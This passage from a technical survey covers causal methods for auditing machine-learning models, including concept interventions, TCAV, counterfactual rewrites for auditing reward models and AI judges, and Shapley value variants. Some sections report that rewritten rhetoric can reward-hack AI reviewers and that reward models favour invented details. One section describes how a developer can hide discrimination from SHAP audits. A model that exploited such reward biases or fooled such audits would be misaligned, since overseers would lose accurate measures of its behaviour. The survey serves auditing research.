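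*DISCO* (2025) derives the independence of prediction and confounder given the label from a causal graph, then imposes it on a model during training. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) develops tests that need only unlabelled data. One application it mentions is checking whether a classifier's output is independent of race or sex given the true label. True labels are often the hardest part of an audit to obtain, particularly in medicine, where a confirmed diagnosis may take months.

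## Intervening on the concepts behind the input

An independence test can show that a model's scores vary with a concept among people who have the same label, but not whether the model uses that concept or another one correlated with it. In the hospital example, the auditor could conclude that the model used the marker because the graph had no other route from the marker to the score once the diagnosis was held fixed. An auditor who can change the concept while keeping the rest of the input the same doesn't have to rely on the graph for this, because any change in the score must come from the change in the concept.

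In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) give the example of a classifier that recognises bicycles. Cars and bicycles often appear together in its training photographs, so its scores for "bicycle" are higher on images that contain cars. If editing the cars out leaves the scores unchanged, the classifier doesn't use cars, and attributing its scores to them would be a confounded explanation.

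Producing the edited input is the hard part. Erasing a printed marker takes a few minutes in an image editor. It is much harder to replace a male doctor in a photograph with a woman in the same clothes and position, or to make a restaurant review more negative about the food without changing anything else.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues treat an image as the effect of the concepts in it, such as objects, background and lighting. Their structural causal model has two equations:

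(C₀, C₁, …, C_k) = h(ε_C)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, C_k, ε_I)

The function h produces the concepts, which may be strongly correlated, and g turns them into an image I. The two ε terms are independent noise. To intervene on C₀, the auditor overwrites its value after h has run and then lets g make the image. The *causal concept effect* (CaCE) of a concept that is either present or absent is the resulting average difference in the output of the classifier f:

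CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

The subscript g is there because the answer depends on how the images are made. A classifier may respond differently to a car pasted into a photograph than to a car that was in the street when the photograph was taken.

Without the do-expressions, the formula gives the ordinary difference between average scores on images with and without the concept, a baseline that Goyal and colleagues call ConExp. In the hospital example, this comparison made the lesion-only model appear to use the marker, although the marker's CaCE for that model is zero.

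An average can hide effects that differ from case to case, so later work also uses an individual version, which Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define for a text x that arose in a situation u:

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

Here U stands for everything about the situation apart from the concepts. If the auditor has the edited text, the individual effect is the model's output on that text minus its output on the original.

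Both quantities require changing one concept alone. Goyal and colleagues call this an important assumption and note that it fails when concepts exclude each other. Because the intervention overwrites C₀ after h has set every concept, the other concepts keep their old values even if C₀ is one of their causes. For example, setting "disease" to present in this way would not add a lesion to the X-ray.

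### Coloured bars

To see how far a correlational method can go wrong, Goyal and colleagues generated images that each contain a single bar. The class is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. Because they can recolour any bar without changing its position or width, they can calculate the causal concept effect (CaCE) exactly.

In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red, compared with only 10% of the vertical ones. A network trained on this dataset could have learned to use colour, but with enough training data it gave the same prediction whichever colour the bar was, so the CaCE of colour was zero. TCAV, the correlational method, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0.

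TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks at a model's internal activations. The auditor collects some images that show the concept and some that don't, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups at one of the model's layers. The direction v that separates them serves as the vector for the concept. As Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, set it out, the score for a class is the share of that class's training images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly along v:

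TCAV = |{x in class k : ∇f_k(x) · v > 0}| / |{x in class k}|

Goyal and colleagues attribute the failure to the correlation between colour and class. Most green bars in the biased dataset are vertical, so a direction that separates green from red may also point partly towards "vertical". The network's score for "vertical" would then rise along that direction even if colour contributed nothing. TCAV counts how many scores rise, not by how much, so a slight tilt towards "vertical" may be enough to cause the failure. Yeh and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a model sorts animals purely by colour, 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The vectors for "cat" and for colour may then lie close together, and TCAV may indicate that the model uses the concept "cat" when it does not.

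The other bar datasets, together with the one just described, show how little the score has to do with the network's actual use of colour:

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

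TCAV gives a score of 1.00 both for a network that ignores colour and for one that relies on it heavily. The table also shows that strong confounding in the training data need not produce a biased model. The network still learned to ignore colour when 90% of the horizontal bars in its training data were red. The three networks that learned to depend on colour were all trained on data in which 98% or 99% of these bars were red.

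TCAV is still useful for explaining models to people. Yeh and colleagues report an experiment in which 50 people had to work out whether a model was using the object in an image or a caption printed below it. Only 52% got it right from maps of the important pixels, whereas nearly everyone did from TCAV scores. Because the scores are easy to understand, a confounded one is also more persuasive.

### A generator in place of the intervention

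Nobody can edit the concepts in ordinary photographs this precisely. Back-door adjustment doesn't help much either, because an auditor can't realistically list every common cause of a concept and the rest of an image. Goyal and colleagues instead train a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) to generate the edited images. This network compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from the code, the class label and the concept label.

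An image generator can estimate how a concept affects a classifier's output in two ways. The simpler one draws a random code, generates one image from it with the concept and one without, and averages the difference in the classifier's output over many draws. The other compresses a real image, flips its concept label, rebuilds it, and compares the classifier's output on the original and the rebuilt image. The second can explain the classifier's output on a chosen set of images, such as those it got wrong.

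For the bars at 99% and 1%, where the true effect is 0.58, the estimate was 0.59 with random codes but only 0.30 with real images. Goyal and colleagues found a similar gap when they pasted objects into photographs of bathrooms and showers. In the most biased dataset, the true effect was 0.69, and the estimates were 0.65 with random codes and 0.35 with real images. The gap may be partly because a real photograph differs from a rebuilt one in more than the concept. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the two kinds of estimate roughly agreed, but they could only be checked against another generator.

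A generator can also inherit the confounding it is supposed to remove, because it learns from the same data as the classifier. If cars and bicycles nearly always appear together, the generator may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. The classifier's score then changes because of the car, and the auditor attributes the change to the bicycle. Goyal and colleagues concede that their VAE probably reduces confounding without eliminating it, and they suggest two checks. The class label, treated as a concept, should have a large effect, and a dummy concept assigned by coin toss should have none. Their VAE passed both on coloured digits, with an effect of 0.003 for the dummy. But a coin toss is correlated with nothing, so the generator has no confounding to inherit for the dummy concept, and the dummy check can't detect inherited confounding, which is the error that matters most here.

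Better generators have made the images more realistic without removing the problem. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows that when an earlier method made young faces old, some of the women acquired dark patches on the chin, because beards and age were correlated among the men in the data. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) warns that for a person whom the classifier already scores as nearly old, even a slight, unintended shift in age during some other edit may flip the prediction. The explanation would then attribute the change in prediction to the concept that the auditor meant to edit.

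*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) traces some unwanted changes to guidance, a setting in diffusion models. These models turn noise into an image step by step, and guidance makes the image match its description more strongly. The description covers every attribute, including those that should stay the same, so stronger guidance exaggerates them all. In mammograms, changing breast density also added more of the circular markers that staff stick on the skin. An auditor using these images to study how a classifier uses density would have introduced the markers as a shortcut.

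Their remedy is to apply separate guidance to the attributes the intervention should change and those it should leave alone. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, ordinary guidance raised the AUC for other attributes by 10.7 points, and separate guidance cut this increase to 0.6. AUC here measures how well a classifier can detect an attribute in the image. But grouping the attributes requires a causal graph, so the auditor still has to rely on one.

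### Human edits in CEBaB

People can edit text more easily than photographs. For CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to change one aspect of each at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). For example, if a review praised the lobster and complained about the waiter, a worker might rewrite it to criticize the lobster or not mention it. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of cases, most labellers agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

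The ratings let researchers compare a concept's effect on a model with its effect on human readers. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the readers' rating by an average of 1.84 stars and the prediction of a fine-tuned BERT model by an average of 1.90. Service had an effect of 0.98 stars on the readers but 1.42 on the model. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of figures well aligned, though by this measure the model gave service considerably too much weight.

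Their main purpose was to test explanation methods. Each method predicts how a model's output will change when a concept changes, and its error is the distance between that prediction and the actual change when the model is given the edited review. Most methods, including TCAV, did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the aspects the edited review should have and uses the difference between the model's outputs on that review and the original as its prediction. One method, which erases a concept from the model's internal representation, tied with the baseline on one of three distance measures.

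The edits may have changed things that nobody labelled, because workers often had to rewrite much of a review to achieve the goal. They also show how a crowdworker imagined the review would read if the customer had had a bad lobster, which may differ from what the customer would have written.

### Structural counterfactuals in LIBERTy

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this problem by specifying how the texts are generated. They define a causal graph and, for each concept, an equation that computes its value from its parents and random noise. A language model, GPT-4o, then turns the concept values into a text. The three datasets are interviews with nurses, used to predict workplace violence; medical forum posts, used to predict a disease; and job applicants' personal statements, used to predict their quality. Each graph has at least eight concepts, including confounders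 and mediators, whereas CEBaB had four concepts in a simple arrangement.

A counterfactual has to hold all the noise fixed, but language models normally choose their words partly at random. Toker and colleagues therefore make GPT-4o deterministic. This alone would yield only one bland text for each combination of concepts, so they also give it a *persona*, with details such as the writer's hobbies and motives, and a *template*, an outline taken mostly from real texts of the same kind. Both are noise variables in the causal model, so they stay fixed when a concept changes.

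Suppose the auditor wants to know how a statement by a male applicant would have read had the applicant been a woman. The procedure is Pearl's:

1. *Abduction* recovers the noise behind the original text. With real data this would be a matter of inference, but here the values are on record, along with the persona and the template.
2. *Action* sets gender to female.
3. *Prediction* runs the equations again with the old noise. Gender affects education and work experience in this graph, so these may change too. GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the updated values, using the same persona and template.

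The third step departs from the original definition of CaCE, which holds the other concepts fixed. Toker and colleagues use the same name for an effect that includes everything that follows from the change. In the hospital example, changing a patient from healthy to ill without changing the lesion has no effect on f. If the illness is allowed to affect the lesion, the lesion rate rises from 20% to 80% and the average score rises by 0.21.

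Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five models. They used an error measure like CEBaB's, for which zero is perfect, and a new measure called order-faithfulness. Order-faithfulness measures whether a method correctly predicts which of two possible changes to a text would raise each class's probability more. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
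|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, pre-trained encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the representation (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

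Matching looks for an existing text that resembles the original but has the new concept value, much like CEBaB's baseline. On average, it works best when similarity is measured with an encoder (a network that turns texts into vectors) trained on the task, but the error differs greatly between the models under study. It was 0.16 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa model and 0.48 for GPT-4o, which had no training on the task. An encoder trained on the task's labels probably sorts texts more like the other trained models do than like GPT-4o does.

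Edits written by a language model did surprisingly poorly, given that such edits had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues argue that they scored well on CEBaB because they imitated human editors, who also make the smallest sufficient change. On LIBERTy, an edit has to agree with the equations. The best of four prompts specified which concepts to hold fixed and which to let change, but the editing model still had to estimate how much they would change.

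### Comparing a model's sensitivity with the true effect

Since the equations also generate the label, Toker and colleagues can work out how much each concept really affects it and compare this with how much it affects a model's predictions. They sum the absolute changes in the probabilities of all classes, so a larger number means a more sensitive model. These are the results for workplace violence:

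| | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 |
| Qwen-2.5, fine-tuned | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.350 | 1.192 | 0.758 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 0.421 | 0.743 | 0.512 |
| Llama-3.1, zero-shot | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 |

Fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 came close to the true effects of gender and age but was too sensitive to race. It was less accurate on the applicants' statements, where its sensitivity to age was 0.503 and the true effect was 0.913. Ordinary training on the generated data therefore doesn't reliably teach a model how strong the effects are.

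The two zero-shot models received only instructions, not the training data. The true effect of age, 1.154, belongs to an invented population, and only a model trained on the generated data could learn that population's equations. GPT-4o's 0.300 is far below the true effect, but so is not an error in the same sense as T5's 0.512. For the zero-shot models, the table shows only how strongly they react to a concept.

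Toker and colleagues suggest that developers trained these models to react less to demographic concepts. That fits most of the figures, but not GPT-4o's 0.724 for race, the highest in its column. All five models are several generations old, so these results don't describe current models.

The disease data have no true effects to compare with, because the task is anticausal, so changing a symptom does not affect the disease. Matching the true effect is a sensible standard only when the concepts cause the label.

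### Rewriting twice to audit reward models

The same approach has been used to audit reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. If the reward model favours long answers for their length, the language model will learn to ramble. Long answers may also be more thorough or better written, which may confound the comparisons of average scores for long and short answers that many people have used to conclude that reward models have a length bias.

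An auditor can ask a language model to rewrite each answer so that only the attribute changes, then compare the scores. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that this also gives misleading results, because the language model makes other corrections as it rewrites. In one test, they added typos to the film reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review started with a vowel, which should not matter to any reward model. One review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling without being asked. The comparison makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

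Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original attribute, and compare the two rewrites with each other. The second rewrite of this review starts with a vowel again, has no typos, and also scores −5.6. The estimated effect is therefore zero, as it should be. In general, let R be the reward, Re(y, w) a rewrite of answer y that gives the attribute the value w, and δ the estimated effect for one answer. Then

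δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute, and

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't.

Averaging δ over all answers gives the attribute's average effect. Separate averages for answers with and without the attribute are also worth reporting, because lengthening short answers may have a larger or smaller effect than shortening long ones.

The proof that this works rests on two assumptions. Rewriting in either direction must introduce the same kinds of unintended change, and these changes must add to the reward without interacting with the attribute. The reward is then A(W, Z) + B(ξ), where W is the attribute, Z is whatever rewriting leaves alone and ξ is whatever it may alter. For an answer that has the attribute,

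δ = [A(1, Z) − A(0, Z)] + [B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁)]

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the first and second rewrite. Both follow the same distribution, so the second bracket averages to zero and only the attribute's effect is left. With a single rewrite, the second bracket would contain the typos of the original and would not cancel.

As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. In another test, they strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the data and measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. That effect should be about zero. The estimate from simple averages changed with the correlation, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed the same.

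On widely used reward models, the double rewrite estimated much smaller effects of length than simple averages did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One model, built to correct another's length bias, had improved less than it seemed and may have started to penalise complexity.

Length is a hard case for the method, however. Lengthening an answer requires adding content and shortening it requires removing some, so the unintended changes may well differ between the two directions, in which case they would not cancel. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions only as sufficient conditions for the method to work, and they accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective. Two rewrites of 25,000 reviews cost only about $60.

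### Later audits of reward models and AI judges

An effect on the reward isn't necessarily a bias, because people may like the attribute too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had human judges, four reward models and three language models evaluate double rewrites. The models preferred answers structured as lists 89.5% of the time, but people also liked structure, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half. The language models chose flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

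The models chose the wordier answer 60.1% of the time, a fairly mild preference. The rewriter had padded these answers with redundant phrases. An instruction to add useful detail would have tested something different, even if it was also called "length". The instruction defines the concept being tested, so two audits of "length" may disagree because they changed different things.

In all these studies the auditor had to think of the attribute first. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) instead uses a language model to propose attributes from answers and their rewards, then keeps and varies the most promising ones. It tests each attribute by rewriting every answer both with and without it. The final tests use rewriters from three companies so that one rewriter's habits can't explain the result. An attribute counts as a bias if the reward model scores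 answers higher with it but a strong language model, standing in for human judges, does not prefer them.

Of 17 candidate preferences in a leading reward model, 10 passed a final test on new data. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. A more worrying one was a preference for quotations from named officials in answers to questions about invented events. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference and tested invented details in general. These raised the reward by 2.52, but the judge preferred the answers that contained them only 16% of the time. So even after a successful intervention, the name an auditor gives to an attribute may be too narrow, or may describe something that only occurs alongside it. In a similar search, *RewardExplainer* (2026) found six suspect preferences in another reward model, including one for polished or prestigious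 language.

Other recent methods deal with rewriting errors directly. *BiasReducer* (2026) pools rewrites in both directions to isolate the changes that rewriting makes regardless of the attribute. *VoirDire* (2026), which combines the verdicts of several AI judges, divides the difference between an original and its rewrite into the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being judged, other side effects, and noise in the judge. It requires the errors to be small compared with the intended change, but doesn't assume that they cancel. The auditor checks the rewrites to try to ensure that the errors are small enough.

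Figures in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) show that this still matters with newer models. The study rewrote the rhetoric of scientific papers and had AI reviewers rate both versions. Among papers that GPT-5.5 had originally rated 3 or lower, the average rating rose from 3.00 to 3.50 after rewrites in the positive direction on novelty, but it also rose to 3.42 after rewrites in the negative direction. Sonnet 5's average rose from 3.00 to 3.38 in both cases. Nearly all of the increase must come from something both kinds of rewrite share, such as smoother prose, or from choosing papers with low ratings, some of which would have been rated higher on a second reading anyway. The direction of the rhetoric accounts for a difference of 0.08 with GPT-5.5 and none with Sonnet 5.

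## Changing input features: direct effects, total effects and the choice between them

Many models take a table of named features, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and age. An auditor can change one of these by typing in a new number, whereas changing a concept in a text or an image takes a rewriter or an image generator. But the auditor must also decide what to do with the other features. After raising an applicant's income, the auditor could leave the debts as they are, set them to the level usual among people with the higher income, or change them only by as much as the extra income would cause. These choices give different measures of how much the model depends on income, and researchers disagree about which to use.

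### Two ways to leave a feature out

Much of the argument has been about Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee's software package SHAP (2017) popularised them as a way to explain single predictions. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the average one. The auditor reveals the features one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the expected output, and averages over all possible orders:

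φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features without i, and v(S) is the expected output given only the features in S. A model can't run with missing inputs, so the auditor has to decide how to fill in the rest. There are two main rules:

- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which draws the missing features from cases that share the known values
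- interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which draws them from the whole population, whatever the known values are

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the choice between the two rules as often the most consequential one in the method. The rules agree in general only when the features are independent.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how far apart they can be. Their model is f = x₁, so it ignores its other input, x₂. Both features are fair binary variables, and in the data they always agree. For the input (1, 1), the values are:

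| Features revealed | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the third row. Under the conditional rule, learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The credit for x₂ is therefore ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25, and x₁ also gets 0.25. Under the interventional rule, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

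Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional answer by treating the model as the causal system. They distinguish a feature's true value, such as a patient's blood pressure, from the number someone types into the model. The typed number is a cause of the output, and an auditor can change it without changing the patient. So v(S) is the expected output after do(X_S = x_S), and the auditor doesn't need to know how blood pressure relates to anything else in the body.

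Janzing and colleagues also note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional rule, but used the interventional one in part of their software because it was easier to compute. Other researchers then worked on better approximations of the conditional rule. Janzing and colleagues saw this as a mistaken correction, because they considered the interventional rule the right one.

In the hospital example, the lesion-only model gives 0.80 to an image with a marker and a lesion, which is 0.30 above its average output. Interventional values attribute all of this difference to the lesion. Conditional values attribute 0.065 of it to the marker, because marked images more often show lesions. An auditor who read this as evidence that the model uses the marker would have a confounded explanation.

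Conditional values also depend on which features the auditor lists. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) proves this for features that duplicate each other. In the example above, x₁ would get 0.5 if it were the only feature listed, 0.25 if one copy were also listed and 0.17 if two were, although the model's output stays the same. If one of the duplicates is a sensitive attribute, two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different numbers.

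Janzing and colleagues also compared the rules on linear models, defining a feature's correct credit as its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean. The interventional values came much closer to this. But the definition already assumes that a feature with a coefficient of zero deserves no credit, which is the point in dispute, so the experiment mostly confirms that the software computes what it should.

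### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither rule is right in general. For example, someone refused a loan wants to know what to change to get a different answer from that bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by either interventional or conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with the population average. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the conditional values had given credit to features that the model barely used.

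Their other case is a biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response to a cancer drug and is not particularly interested in the model. Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Some of the dropped genes were true causes, and conditional values recovered more of these by spreading credit across the group. Interventional values did about as well when used with an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight across correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

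Conditional values can also be used to detect that a model depends implicitly on a feature the developer left out. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under conditional values because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest checking for excluded sensitive attributes in this way, though they note that an ordinary correlation analysis would work as well.

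The loan test favours interventional values by design, because it changes one input and leaves the others alone, as those values assume. Real applicants can't always change just one input. Paying off a debt may also raise a credit score, and then neither kind of value predicts the new decision.

### Inputs that never occur

Critics of interventional values usually object that they require running the model on unrealistic inputs. For f = x₁, the calculation includes the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a third feature that is always the product of the first two. Changing any feature alone breaks this rule, and the model's output on the resulting input depends on how it happens to extrapolate. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but behaves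 fairly on the unrealistic ones that SHAP generates, so that its explanations hide the discrimination.

One reply draws on Janzing and colleagues' distinction between true features and inputs. The model is a function that returns an output for every possible input, and the question is how this function behaves. Unusual combinations are also worth testing in an audit for shortcuts. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ give identical outputs when the features agree and differ only on inputs such as (1, 0). If the correlation between the features later breaks, one model may fail badly and the other may not.

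This reply is convincing when the odd combination could occur later, as with a marked X-ray from a new hospital, but weak for the product feature, which will always equal the product of its inputs. The objection doesn't affect the hospital example, because 28% of images already have a marker without a lesion or a lesion without a marker. Chen and colleagues suggest rebuilding models around independent underlying factors where possible, which would make the two kinds of value equal.

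### Letting the graph decide what moves

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead defines v(S) as the expected output after an intervention on the real features. The intervention also changes anything those features affect, but not features that are merely correlated with them. Each feature's credit splits into a direct part, from changing the feature alone, and an indirect part, from the changes it causes in other features. Janzing and colleagues' values have only a direct part. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) treats them as the special case in which the inputs do not affect one another.

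An "asymmetric" variant by Frye and colleagues averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) gives its formulas for two features. For f = x₁ and the input (1, 1), all these rules together give:

| Rule | Assumed graph | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | none needed | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | none needed | 0.25 | 0.25 |
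| Causal | x₁ → x₂, or a common cause | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal | x₂ → x₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Asymmetric | x₁ → x₂ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | x₂ → x₁ | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, all the credit goes to a feature that the model never reads. This is sensible if the auditor wants to know what originally led to the output, but misleading if they want to know what the model responds to.

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a causal Shapley value is also not the same as a causal effect. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 raises the output by 0.5 above its average. The causal Shapley value of x₂ is only 0.25, because the auditor fixes x₁ first in half of the orderings.

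The term "SHAP values" is still used for both interventional and conditional values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent versions of widely used SHAP software default to interventional values, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as the standard. A reader who sees only "SHAP values" in an audit report therefore can't tell whether a high value means that the model uses the feature.

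### Partial dependence and the back-door formula

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw it, the auditor sets the feature to some value x in every record, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values of x:

PD(x) = E[f(x, X_others)]

The partial dependence function is the interventional v(S) for a single feature. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that it is also Pearl's back-door formula, with all the other inputs as the adjustment set. The partial dependence plot therefore shows the feature's effect on the real outcome if the model estimates the expected outcome well, the other inputs block every back-door path, and the feature affects none of them.

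In the hospital example, the partial dependence of the model f on the marker is 0.785 when the marker is present and 0.215 when it is absent. The difference of 0.57 is the marker's effect on the score. It is not the marker's effect on the disease, because the model's other input, the lesion, does not block the path M ← H → Y. If the developer instead trained a model on the marker and the hospital, the hospital would block this path, and the plot for the marker would be flat at 0.5, correctly showing that the marker does not cause the disease.

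Zhao and Hastie applied the method to air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that pollution does not affect the other predictors, such as crime and distance from the centre, and that these predictors block all back-door paths. In plots from three kinds of model, prices hardly changed until nitric oxides reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then fell. They left open whether pollution caused the fall or whether it came from confounding that the other predictors did not account for.

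### Causal Dependence Plots

When a feature affects other inputs, a partial dependence plot shows only its direct effect on the model. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) describes a way to also plot its indirect effects through those inputs. The auditor supplies a structural causal model of the inputs, and the method adds the trained model's prediction to it as another variable.

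In their example, a model predicts graduates' starting salaries S from parental income P and school funding F. The equations behind the simulated data are

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

Suppose a model has learned the second equation exactly and the auditor raises P from 0 to 1. The plots answer different questions about this change:

- The *total dependence plot* lets funding respond to income and keeps each record's noise. Funding rises by 2 and the direct term falls by 1, so the prediction rises by 1.
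- The *natural direct dependence plot* keeps funding at its recorded value, so the prediction falls by 1. Loftus and colleagues prove that this plot is identical to a partial dependence plot.
- The *natural indirect dependence plot* changes funding as if income had risen but gives the model the original income, so the prediction rises by 2.

In practice, the model predicts higher salaries for children of richer parents, but an auditor who saw only the partial dependence plot would conclude that it predicts lower ones.

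Trained models can also get the individual parts of a total effect wrong. In a random forest trained on these data, the direct-effect curve for income rose, although the true curve falls. This is probably because income and funding are so closely related in the data that the forest had few examples from which to separate their effects. An auditor who is unsure of the causal graph can use the method to plot the range of curves that several candidate graphs imply.

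### Testing a black box against a declared graph

*CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) uses the same distinction to test machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data or features from a trained model. In one example, a lender is no longer allowed to use applicants' precise location. The developer removes location from the model but keeps commute distance, which depends on it, so the prediction still changes if an applicant moves house.

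CAFÉ needs only the model's predictions, some data and a graph in which the auditor declares what the forbidden feature affects. It works as follows:

1. Fit an equation to the data for each input that the feature affects, directly or through other inputs.
2. Choose two values of the feature. For a numerical feature these are by default its 10th and 90th percentiles.
3. For each test case, set the feature to each value in turn and recalculate everything it affects, keeping whatever part of the case's original values the equations don't explain.
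4. Run the model on both versions and take the absolute difference between the predictions.
5. Average these differences over all cases, and report a failure if the result is reliably above a tolerance, which is zero in the experiments.

When the auditor changes a feature, inputs related to it only through a common cause stay fixed. In the loan example, income and location are correlated only through a common cause, so CAFÉ doesn't count income's influence. To locate a failure, the auditor can repeat the test with all other inputs held fixed, which gives the direct effect, or let the change spread along only one path.

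The main experiments used two standard simulated networks, Insurance (27 variables) and ALARM (37). For each, Mazhar and Galhotra tested 60 models, produced by four unlearning methods, that all still depended on the feature, and 15 clean models that used neither the feature nor anything it affects.

| Test | Failures found, Insurance / ALARM | Found when retrained without the feature | Clean models wrongly flagged |
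|---|---|---|---|
| Changing only the feature (including SHAP) | 75% / 75% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Back-door adjustment | 50% / 2% | 47% / 0% | 0% / 7% |
| Difference in positive predictions between groups | 18% / 0% | 27% / 0% | 40% / 0% |
| Recovering the feature from predictions | 27% / 12% | 13% / 7% | 33% / 13% |
| CAFÉ | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Retraining without the feature left 84% of its influence in place on Insurance and 93% on ALARM. SHAP and similar tests detected no problem in any of these models, because they measure direct effects and a removed input has none.

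Some of CAFÉ's success follows from the set-up. Tests that change a feature alone measure its direct effect, so they could not have found influence that travels through other inputs. CAFÉ also can't flag a clean model when CAFÉ's graph is right, because the two versions of each case are identical in the inputs that model uses. The results for the size of the influence are more informative, because the fitted equations could have been wrong. CAFÉ ranked pairs of features correctly by influence 92–93% of the time, compared with at most 71% for the other tests.

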